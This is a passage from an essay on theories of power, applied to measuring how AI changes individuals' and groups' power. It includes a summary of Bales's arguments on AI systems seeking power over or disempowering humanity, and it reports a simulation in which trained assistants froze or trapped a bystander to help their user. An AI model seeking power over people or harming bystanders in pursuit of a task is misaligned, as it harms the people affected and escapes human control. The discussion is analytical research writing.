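Pansardi proposes dropping Morriss's term "ableness" because power, as she defines it, already includes the social conditions that actually hold. When the owner's excellent letter goes to a reviewer with no authority to change scores, Pansardi would say that the owner has no power to overturn the refusal, while Morriss would say that the owner has the ability but lacks the ableness. Both would expect the letter to fail. Morriss's distinction is still useful here because it shows that the reviewer's authority has to change and that a better letter would make no difference.

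### Huts, cars and highway robbers

In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss (2012) agrees that people depend on one another, but he says this is a substantive point about how people live, not a conceptual one about what "power" means.

Morriss finds the same point about dependence in Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975), in which Friday goes home and tells his people what Crusoe said about England. The country is much colder than theirs, yet people there can live indoors only if they can afford to pay somebody, because lords own the land. The islanders find this ridiculous. "Able to live indoors" means the same thing for an islander as for an English tenant, but only the tenant needs a landlord's agreement. We learn this from facts about England, not by analysing the word "able". Morriss thinks people need reminding of such facts, and mentions an Irish property developer who argued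 that the state could not take his palatial house towards his debts because he had built it himself.

Morriss also wants a narrower idea of power-over. A woman who buys a car at the asking price gets the dealer to hand over a car he would otherwise have kept, so on a literal reading of Dahl's definition she has power over him. It seems odd to group her with a highway robber, because the robber gives his victim a new and unwelcome choice, whereas the buyer accepts terms the dealer set. Morriss allows that a skilled haggler may be somewhat like the robber if she changes the dealer's incentives. But he assumes that a professional dealer has a price below which he will not sell, however well she haggles. He concludes that we need a richer vocabulary for what people do to one another.

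His point matters for AI because people get much of the new capability through ordinary purchases. If paying for something gave the buyer power over the seller, the workshop owner would gain power over an AI company every time she paid her monthly bill. An assessor who recorded that would end up with many entries that don't show who is at whose mercy. It is more useful to record what the company could make her do by threatening to withdraw the service.

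In her rejoinder, Pansardi maintained that a relational reading best captures how social and political theorists use the concept. Morriss had complained that she never defined power-over precisely. She answered that she was comparing two families of definitions, one based on abilities and the other on relations, not defending a particular definition. Her answer is reasonable if the aim is to describe what political theorists study, since few of them write about objects such as boulders. But someone assessing AI also has to record the effects of things like stock-keeping programs, which make up much of what AI adds to people's lives, and a concept built for political conflict is poorly suited to that.

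*Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) describes the exchange as inconclusive and takes an intermediate position. Its notes contain a useful test for power-over. A has power over B only if B can realistically anticipate what A will do, based on how A has treated B or other people. The article quotes the sociologist Dennis Wrong, who gives the example of a man who stays indoors out of a paranoid fear that his neighbours will attack him. We would not say that the neighbours have power over him.

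The workshop owner turns down large orders because she thinks they would lower her credit score. The bank has power over her if it has cut the overdrafts of other firms that took such orders. If she is instead acting on a baseless rumour from a trade forum, she still loses the orders, but the bank does not have this power over her.

The article also maintains that B always has to decide whether to comply, even when refusing would have severe consequences. The French political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel wrote that the man who gets others to act makes history, but that the man he speaks to decides whether to act.

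### Power over people who do not resist

Abizadeh agrees with Morriss and Dowding that power-over reduces to power-to. He thinks people who deny this are confusing power over somebody with power to succeed despite resistance. The confusion is easy to make, since Max Weber's classic definition of power, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Abizadeh rejects both of the traditions that Kolodny traces to Weber, one holding that all social power overcomes resistance and the other that all social power is power over others.

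Overcoming resistance and having power over people can each occur without the other. A woman who builds an extension after her neighbour has objected to the planning application succeeds despite resistance, but she doesn't get the neighbour to do anything. An honourable basketball coach has power over players who are happy to do as he says. Power-over therefore doesn't require a struggle. It is a capacity to bring about outcomes that consist of other people's conduct, which makes it a kind of power-to. Someone who pictures power-over as a struggle, and power-to as acting unopposed, will naturally think that neither could be a kind of the other.

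A case in Abizadeh's 2025 article gives another reason to accept the reduction. An aspiring leader orders her would-be subjects to march, and they loudly refuse. She would score high on Dahl's subtraction, because nobody would have shouted if she had kept quiet. But causing the refusal does not show that she has power over them, since she did not want them to refuse. For Abizadeh, the core of an agent's power is the capacity to obtain what she might want. We test for it by asking whether the outcome would come about if she favoured it. The same test applies to fences and crowds, as we would expect if power over people were one case of a more general power to get things.

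The test also covers power that its holder dislikes. John Stuart Mill deplored the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. He still had that power, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to, and he could not free her from it without a change in the law. Similarly, an AI company may sincerely not want to control its users, but this does not show that it couldn't.

Abizadeh disagrees with Dowding about whether people have power when they get what they want without acting. Dowding calls benefits that people receive passively from their position in society "systematic luck" and does not count them as power. Abizadeh thinks they often are. He gives the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. Suppose the bank likes cautious customers and has never told anyone to avoid large orders, but owners avoid them anyway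 because of how banks usually behave. Someone who follows Dowding might record only that the bank is lucky, while someone who follows Abizadeh could record that it has power over the owners. This disagreement probably affects an assessment more than whether power-over is a subset of power-to, on which they agree.

### No exchange rate

Suppose Morriss, Dowding and Abizadeh are right, and every entry in the workshop owner's account is a form of power-to. We still wouldn't know how many contracts would make up for losing a vote on business rates. Speaking Portuguese and plastering a wall are both skills, but nobody can say how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Things of the same kind can go in one account only if they can also be measured in a common unit, and reducing power-over to power-to doesn't provide one.

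Morriss noticed that even powers of the same sort can be hard to add up. A buyer might have enough money for any one of the cars on a forecourt but not for all of them, so listing a separate power for each car would make her sound much richer than she is. The workshop owner's time is limited in the same way. She could use her AI model tonight to draft a contract, improve her stock-keeping program or prepare an appeal to the bank. A supplier's brochure might list all three, but she has time for only one.

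Morriss thinks powers over people are even harder to add up. If you can buy B's car or C's car but not both, it is unclear how much power you have over B. The bank is in a similar position with its two hundred small customers. It could call in any one of their overdrafts without much trouble, but if it called them all in at once, it might lose most of its small-business trade. Every owner is exposed to the bank, but if we added up the two hundred exposures, we would credit the bank with a power it could not afford to use.

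Pansardi's position suggests a different warning, that an assessor may count the same power twice. Suppose she records that the bank can get small firms to turn down large orders, and then records separately that the bank has power over small firms. If the orders are the only thing the bank can affect, the two entries record the same fact. Anyone who accepts the reduction should worry about this too, because on that view the bank's power over the firms is already one of the things it can do.

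Even if power-to and power-over are distinct, a change in one can come with a change in the other. Suppose the bank lends the workshop owner £20,000 for a computer-controlled cutting machine and can demand early repayment. The loan lets her make chairs that she could not make before, but it also gives the bank new power over her. An assessor who looked only at the chairs would miss the bank's new power.

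Whichever side of the dispute is right, we still have to find out whether the owner's gains are big enough to make up for her losses, and whether the gains helped cause those losses.

### "AI gains power, so people lose it"

People who worry about AI sometimes reason from the power of AI systems to the weakness of humans. Bales has examined this step in detail. In its simplest form the argument goes like this:

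1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So other parties, probably including humans, will lose power.

The second premise is an old idea, and it appeals to people who think mainly of wars and elections. It is often called the claim that power is zero-sum. Bales avoids that term because gains and losses can sum to zero only if they reduce to a common measure, which was the problem with the workshop owner's account. He says instead that, if the premise were true, power would have a "dual nature", meaning that each party's empowerment comes with another's disempowerment, without any claim about amounts.

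Each premise is most plausible for a different sense of power. The usual case for the first premise is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which is about power-to. It says that things like money, computers and energy will help an AI system reach whatever goal it has, so systems with many different goals will try to get them. The second premise is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it is false of power-to. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can patients whose health improves. The argument is valid only if "power" means the same thing throughout, and then either the first premise loses its usual support or the second is false.

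Bales sums this up by saying that power-over has a dual nature and power-to does not. Allen's example of the coach shows that the claim about power-over is a little too strong. Somebody is always subject to power-over, but that person isn't always worse off or disempowered. Only domination, the illegitimate kind of power-over, disadvantages somebody by definition.

The argument would still fail if power-over were a kind of power-to. The second premise would be true of at most that kind, and an AI system's gains might all be of other kinds. If Pansardi is right that both terms refer to the same social facts, the equivocation is harder to spot, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. For example, when the workshop owner buys oak, she changes the timber merchant's incentives, and he is glad of the sale.

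It would be the same mistake to conclude that the public has become less powerful just because AI companies have become very powerful. A company's new ability to translate documents or predict the shapes of proteins doesn't show that anyone else has lost power. But if a council can no longer set business rates without one company's system, the council has lost the ability to set them independently.

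### Two arguments that do not equivocate

Bales thinks the conclusion may still be true and offers two better arguments for it. In both, he assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power, and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing.

In one of them, AI systems gain power over people. They might seek it because human labour could help them reach their goals, and because people left to themselves might switch them off or build a rival. If AI systems controlled people for these reasons, they would be acting for their own ends, which is enough to make their control domination on one of the views that Amy Allen describes.

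How much else people would lose depends on the systems' goals. Bales distinguishes narrowly scoped goals from broadly scoped ones, which cover long periods and large scales. An AI system whose goal is to advise within the next minute on whether to buy a certain stock has little use for control over civilisation. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might try to get as much work out of people as it could, and might treat even slight interference as a threat worth suppressing.

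This argument works only if AI capabilities fall within an intermediate range, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A system that is too weak cannot get power over people, while one far stronger than people has little reason to want it, because it can do the work better itself and need not fear them. As a reason to expect AI to reach the zone, Bales suggests that capabilities may grow fairly continuously and so pass through it. But the zone may be empty, because any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to need them. AI control over people might also be temporary, ending once the systems became too capable to have any interest in keeping it.

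Bales also mentions that a system could be strong in the ways that help it seize power but weak in others, so that it still benefited from human work. This seems to me the most plausible way for the zone to exist. He says elsewhere in the article that systems that seem superhuman can fail in ways humans never would, and people would be useful for whatever such a system did badly.

Even inside the zone, a system might prefer to pay people rather than use force, because people could retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, or ally with a rival system. Bales compares this with relations between countries, which often do better by trading for what another nation produces than by going to war for it. He cites economists who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each country then relies less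 on any one of the others. So having several advanced AI systems could help people by giving them possible allies, but it could also make people less safe by making trade with them easier to replace.

People could lose power even through peaceful trade. Critics have accused the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of foreign infrastructure projects, of using economic ties to control weaker countries. But someone who predicts that AI systems will disempower people through trade has to explain how, which is harder than explaining how conquest would disempower them.

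The other repaired argument is that an agent can disempower others by how it gets power-to or by what it does with it, so AI systems need not control anybody to disempower people. Bales's main example is acquiring resources. A company that invents a new way of mining may leave everyone with more metal, but if easily mined ore is limited, a company that takes it leaves less for everyone else. Theft is an even clearer case. On the use of power-to, Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what will be possible for generations to come, though that person gives those generations no orders.

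This argument has no Goldilocks zone, because an AI system could take what people need even if they were neither useful nor a threat to it. But the argument depends heavily on the system having broad goals, since modest aims require only modest resources. A system whose goals always called for more resources might take nearly everything, including, in the extreme version described by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the atoms in human bodies. Bales calls this a chilling thought and adds that nobody has established that AI systems will have goals of that kind.

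Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower humanity, including that some systems will have broadly scoped goals, that goal-driven systems will outnumber humans, and that force will work better for them than cooperation. Disempowerment does not require all ten to be true, and it would not be certain even if they were. Bales thinks the case for it is relatively strong if the strong assumptions made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom hold. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the matter as unsettled. In a footnote he says he leans towards scepticism about AI takeover, though he does not argue for that view there.

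### Losses that nobody sought

Bales's doubts are mostly about whether AI systems will want power and be able to take it. But people can slowly lose control even if AI systems don't want power and couldn't take it. He acknowledges this at the start of his article, where he says that using AI in ever more settings might make the world so complex that humans struggle to understand it or shape what happens. He sets that possibility aside to concentrate on takeover. He also suggests in his notes that many systems with narrow goals could together have the effect of one system with a broad goal, and compares them to plagues of locusts, which can strip whole areas of vegetation.

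Bales's scepticism about takeover therefore gives little reassurance about the workshop owner's town. Residents can lose their say over business rates if councillors follow the council's software out of habit, even though the software does not want anything in the sense that matters to his argument. The residents would then lose power without anyone gaining it, which is the reverse of the cancer example.

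## Measuring what AI adds to an individual's power

To weigh the residents' loss against their gains, an assessor needs to know how much AI has added to what each of them can do. Counting what people produce with AI is the easiest method, but it can mislead, because some of a person's new power depends on how others respond, and much of what she produces may never get her what she wanted.

### A boiler and a landlord

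Dowding defines *outcome power* as the ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. Social power is the narrower kind that works by deliberately changing other people's incentives. The change has to be deliberate because nearly everything a person does changes somebody's incentives a little. One test is whether the person changed incentives in order to get the outcome or only as a side effect.

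Suppose a tenant's boiler stops in January and her landlord ignores her messages. She gives the error code to an AI model, learns that a drainage pipe has frozen, and thaws it with warm water. She has gained outcome power, because she would have got her heating back even if the landlord had never heard about the repair. The repair also changes his incentives, since he no longer has an angry tenant and may put off replacing an old boiler, but that is a side effect.

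In March the boiler fails for good. This time she uses the AI model to put her messages in order, find out what the law requires of landlords, and prepare a claim for a new boiler and compensation. The landlord reads it and offers to settle. She would have got nothing if the claim had not made refusal more expensive for him, so she exercised social power by changing his incentives.

In an interview with Boag for the magazine *New Philosopher*, Dowding listed the resources that give people this kind of power: information, authority, threats and offers, incentives that apply whatever the other person does (such as a tax on salt), and reputation. The tenant's AI model gives her information and makes her threat believable, but it can't give her a reputation for carrying out threats. Dowding's example of reputation is a bullied child who is so stubborn that the bully gives up. A landlord who has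 received forty well-written claims from tenants who never went to court will probably ignore the next one.

An assessor also has to subtract what would have happened anyway. Barry used *luck* for the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* for how much trying increases it. Suppose landlords replace a dead boiler within a month in 30 per cent of cases when the tenant does nothing, in 50 per cent when she writes her own claim, and in 75 per cent when she writes it with AI. Her decisiveness is 20 percentage points without AI and 45 with it, so AI has added 25. A company that advertised the 75 per cent would be taking credit for 30 points of luck and 20 points that tenants could add without AI.

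### When the landlord has the same AI

The tenant's bargaining gain depends on what the landlord can do in reply. Suppose that a court would award her *W* if she won, that her chance of winning is *p*, and that going to court would cost her *c*ₜ and the landlord *c*ₗ, with each side paying its own costs. She should accept nothing less than she could expect from going to court, and he should pay nothing more than court would cost him on average. So if her threat to sue is credible, they can settle for any sum between

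*pW* − *c*ₜ and *pW* + *c*ₗ

Suppose a tenant suing her landlord has a one in two chance of winning £3,000. If she needs a solicitor who charges £2,000, she can expect to lose £500 by suing, so the landlord can ignore her. With AI her costs fall to £200, and she can expect to gain £1,300. If the landlord still needs a solicitor, at £1,500, going to court would cost him £3,000 on average. Any settlement between £1,300 and £3,000 would then be better for both of them than going to court, and if they settle at the midpoint he pays £2,150.

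Now suppose the landlord gets the same AI and his costs also fall to £200. He will pay no more than £1,700, and splitting the difference gives her £1,500. If he also uses it to find weaknesses in her claim, and her chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, she gets £1,200. She has lost nearly half her gain but is still much better off than when he could ignore her. At these costs, her threat would stop being credible only if her chance of winning fell below about 7 per cent.

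The landlord might instead try to make the dispute harder for her to continue. Lukes and his co-author LaDawn Haglund point out in *Power and Luck* that American companies can prolong a dispute with workers until the workers no longer have the means to continue. A landlord with an AI model could send long replies and requests for documents with little effort. The tenant could answer them with her own model, but she would still have to find time to check what it wrote. Dowding told Boag that something similar happened with social media, which protesters used to organise before governments and others who already had power began using it too.

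Gains that need nobody's agreement can last when everyone has the same tool. For example, a tenant who thaws a frozen pipe with AI's help still benefits if her landlord uses AI too. But gains in bargaining against someone may shrink once that person has the tool. This is a good reason to record the two kinds of gain separately, even if both are forms of power-to.

### Counting the outcomes a person can reach

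Some AI researchers measure power without asking what anybody wants. They call their measure *empowerment*, in a much narrower sense than Freire's or Kabeer's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the standard definition, which is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. For an action *A* and a resulting state *S*, it is

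*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state before you know the action, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know it.

In a deterministic setting, where each action has one certain result, the last term is zero. *H*(*S*) is then largest when the agent's choices make all reachable outcomes equally likely. With *n* distinct outcomes, the maximum is log₂ *n*. Someone who can reach 4 outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach 16 has 4 bits, since each doubling of the outcomes adds one bit. Two actions that lead to the same outcome count only once.

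The measure also covers unreliable control. A switch that always turns the tenant's boiler on or off as she chooses gives her 1 bit. If the boiler does the opposite of what she chose one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If it comes on at random whatever she does, she has none, even though her flat is sometimes warm. The measure therefore fits the distinction between power and luck quite well.

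But a person can have many options that she doesn't understand. Suppose the tenant's new boiler has sixteen unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably does something different. She has 4 bits of empowerment, but if she wants hot water, she has to guess which button to press. Abizadeh's test is whether an outcome would come about if she favoured it, and by that test she has little power over her hot water. An assessor could instead count only the outcomes she can bring about on purpose. If she knew what four of the buttons did, she would have 2 bits, and an AI model that explained the other twelve would raise the figure to 4.

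This correction still treats all outcomes as equally important. A choice of sixteen display colours would count for more than a choice between a warm flat and a cold one, so somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes matter before counting the outcomes.

Yang and colleagues use *effective empowerment*, which leaves out the maximum and is calculated from the actions an agent tends to take. Applying it to people creates another problem. A tenant who always leaves her thermostat at 19 degrees would score zero because her choice never varies, even though she could turn it up whenever she liked. An assessor who relied on this score would commit the exercise fallacy.

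### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowerment scores are useful for studying how an assistant that serves one person affects someone else nearby. Yang and colleagues simulated worlds on a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards goal squares and get a new goal whenever they reach one. Walls and boxes block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither version received any reward for helping the bystander or avoiding harm to them.

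They then compared the bystander's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, when the assistant was the trained one and when it acted at random. If empowerment was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
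|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of training goal made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no statistically significant difference for the two weaker ones, so more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way. The assistant that estimated the user's empowerment instead had less reason to do this, because its estimate already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

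The harm also took different forms. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. The second case counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free the bystander by accident. An assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as trapped.

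Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers chose to weight the two equally, and they acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't determine whom to favour.

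These percentages don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders. The simulated bystanders follow fixed rules and never learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it, and the percentages show how often they lost empowerment, not how much. But the experiment shows that an assistant can reduce someone's control without having any goal that concerns that person. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few good meeting rooms, which makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own work. Measuring only what the manager gained would miss this effect on her colleagues.

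### More code, and what came of it

Studies of people at work mostly count output, and the best data come from software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests merged per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

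Some of that rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the output of other developers at the company in the same months. They used the 564 developers who had at least three active months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but this figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

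The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. He and his colleagues warn, though, that their checks do not show the value of the added code. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, but that would not reveal slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

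This decline in review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap.

It is also unclear whose power grew. The chief technology officer wanted more pull requests and got them. The engineers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. An engineer who hoped AI would let her go home earlier may have become much more productive without getting what she wanted.

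*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output closer to what users receive. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With the full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, developers recorded 180 per cent more *commits* (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions of a program).

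Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human work. A simplified version of their model with one stage makes this concrete. Let *C* be the amount of code, *L* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* the finished output. If code and effort have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

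*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*L*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *L* both start at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by about 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only about 26 per cent, because human effort stays fixed. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would put a ceiling on output.

A release can still fail to find users. Demirer and colleagues also studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, measuring use through ratings or downloads. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, though SourceForge saw hardly any increase. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and more new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, developers who wanted to publish an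 app have gained more than those who wanted people to use it. Developers who want users are in a position similar to the tenant's, because their rivals have the same AI and compete for the same people's attention.

### Asking people to try

Power is what someone could do if she tried, which the software studies don't measure directly because they record what developers did. A randomised trial comes closer, because the researchers can give everybody the same goal and see who reaches it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked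 without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with LLMs did tend to get further, with a larger share succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If Hong and colleagues had counted completed steps instead, they would have reported a benefit from AI at nearly every step, even though no more people completed all three tasks.

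Nine successes are too few to show that LLMs made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them, and they describe the trial as underpowered. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model afterwards, their best estimate was that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more. It is better evidence that progress on a task does not guarantee completion than it is of how much current AI adds.

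Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had LLMs came to think that the models were helping them less, while participants without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

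## Measuring people's share in shared decisions

Counting output and running trials can show what someone is able to do for herself. The workshop owner's say over business rates needs a different measure, because she never sets them alone. Voting is the easiest case to start with, since anyone who knows the rules can calculate a vote's power before the vote takes place.

### One vote among five

Suppose a panel of five residents sets the town's business rates by majority vote. The *Banzhaf measure* of a member's power is the fraction of the other members' possible voting combinations in which her vote changes the result. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (2023) notes that Penrose (1946), Banzhaf (1964) and Coleman (1971) each arrived at it independently.

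The other four members can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The fifth member's vote matters only when they split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16. Her power is therefore 6/16, or 0.375.

Suppose the council now gives a machine three votes and requires five of the eight votes to pass a proposal. For any one resident, the other voters are four residents and the machine, who can vote in 32 ways. Her vote matters when they cast exactly four votes in favour. This happens in 4 ways with the machine and one other resident voting yes, and in 1 way with all four other residents voting yes and the machine voting no. Her power is therefore 5/32, or 0.156, less than half of what it was, even though she still has her vote. The machine's votes matter when two, three or four of the five residents vote yes, which happens in 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 of 32 ways, so its power is 25/32, or 0.781. It has three times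 as many votes as a resident but five times as much power.

Voting theorists often rescale these figures so that they add up to one. Each resident's figure then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the machine's is 0.5. The rescaled figures are useful for comparing members, but a loss that everyone shares may not show up in them. If the original panel had to be unanimous, each resident's vote would matter in only 1 of 16 cases, yet each rescaled share would still be 0.2. To find out whether people have lost power, an assessor should use the unscaled fraction.

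The fraction can also mislead about vetoes. If the council required six votes out of eight, nothing could pass without the machine, because the five residents have only five votes. Yet the machine's fraction would fall to 0.5, because it would need three residents to agree with it instead of two, and each resident's would rise to 0.188. An assessor should therefore check separately whether a machine can block everything. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out conditions that a good measure should meet when a voter has a veto, and tests the Banzhaf measure and two rivals against them.

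In large electorates, each person's power is small. With *N* voters and a simple majority, it is roughly √(2/(π*N*)), so a town with four times as many voters gives each of them half as much power. In a town of 10,000 voters, each voter's power is about 0.008. If the council replaced a town-wide vote with a computer program, the voters as a group would lose all their control over the decision. An assessor who looked only at individuals would report a trivial change, because each voter would lose less than one percentage point of power.

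### One adviser for everybody

A machine doesn't need any votes to influence the panel. Suppose the five residents keep all the votes, but all of them consult the same AI adviser. Each follows its recommendation 80 per cent of the time and otherwise votes at random. Since a random vote agrees with the adviser half the time, each resident votes for its recommendation with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

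The adviser's recommendation wins if at least three of the five residents vote for it. The chances that exactly five, four or three do so are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, so it wins with a probability of 0.991. The Banzhaf measure is still 0.375 for each resident and zero for the adviser.

The Banzhaf measure accurately reflects the voting rules but leaves out how people behave. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh, 2021) explains that the measure's usual interpretation assumes each voter is equally likely to vote either way and that votes are independent. Theorists call power calculated from the voting rules alone *a priori*. *A posteriori* power also takes account of what the voters want and how they are likely to act on it. Morriss connects this distinction with his own between ability and ableness. The a priori figure measures what the rules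 allow a member to do, while the a posteriori figure measures what she can do given how her colleagues actually vote.

The a posteriori figure weights each way the others could vote by its probability. If each of the other four follows the adviser's view with probability 0.9, they split two against two with probability 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.049. A resident's chance of deciding the result therefore falls from 37.5 per cent to about 5 per cent under the same voting rules.

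This happens because the residents share an adviser. If each had a separate one, and the five advisers' views were unrelated and equally likely to favour either side, the votes would be independent again. Each resident would be back at 0.375, and each adviser's view would win only 65 per cent of the time. But five products that run on the same underlying model might nearly always agree, which would leave the panel in much the same position as with one adviser. An assessor should therefore find out how often the advisers disagree, as well as how many there are.

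The residents still have some power, because any three of them can reject a recommendation whenever they choose. Ignoring this because they rarely do it would be the exercise fallacy. How much power they have in practice depends on whether they would notice a bad recommendation and have the time and confidence to vote against it.

### Why following good advice need not be a loss

People who follow good advice may get what they want more often. Suppose the panel has to decide whether an old bridge is safe, and each member, judging alone, is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority of five independent members will be right about 68 per cent of the time. If the members follow an adviser in the same way as before, and the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, the panel will be right about 89 per cent of the time. They all want to close the bridge only if it is dangerous, so the adviser has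 made them more likely to achieve what they want.

An adviser that is only as good as a typical member would make the panel worse. Independent members can outvote each other's mistakes, but members who share an adviser tend to make the same mistakes. If the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, the panel will be right roughly 60 per cent of the time too. In this example, the adviser helps only if it is right more than about 69 per cent of the time, which is how often the panel is right without it. Somebody who compared the adviser only with individual members would overrate it.

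Business rates have no correct answer of this kind. A supermarket and a furniture workshop may want different rates without either being mistaken, so a recommendation that favours one of them settles a conflict of interest. But residents who follow it don't necessarily lose control if they have chosen the aims that the adviser serves and would drop the adviser if it stopped serving those aims. If they can't tell what its aims are, they have much less control than they seem to have when they vote.

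### The final say in Polish job centres

From 2014, staff at Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people and entered the answers into a computer program, which assigned each person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get very little. Staff had the final say on the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they changed it in fewer than one case in a hundred.

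The program used a simple scoring system, far less advanced than modern AI, but the figure is just as hard to interpret. Staff would rarely change the profiles if the program were nearly always right, or if they had stopped thinking about whether it was. Panoptykon's researchers suggested that staff lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the program was objective. All of these would discourage staff from changing profiles, even wrong ones. In Morriss's terms, the staff had the ability to overrule the program but may often have lacked the ableness.

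An employee who deferred to the program every day had little influence over it, but people outside the job centres still had some control. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set the basis for profiling in a statute instead of leaving it to a ministerial regulation, and the government ended the scheme the following year.

### Who holds the power that people lose

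If the panel's members no longer decide the rates, perhaps the machine does. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right. They want policymakers to treat these systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their reason is that AI systems screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement, and so have effects that we usually associate with organisations. They don't claim that such systems are persons or have minds.

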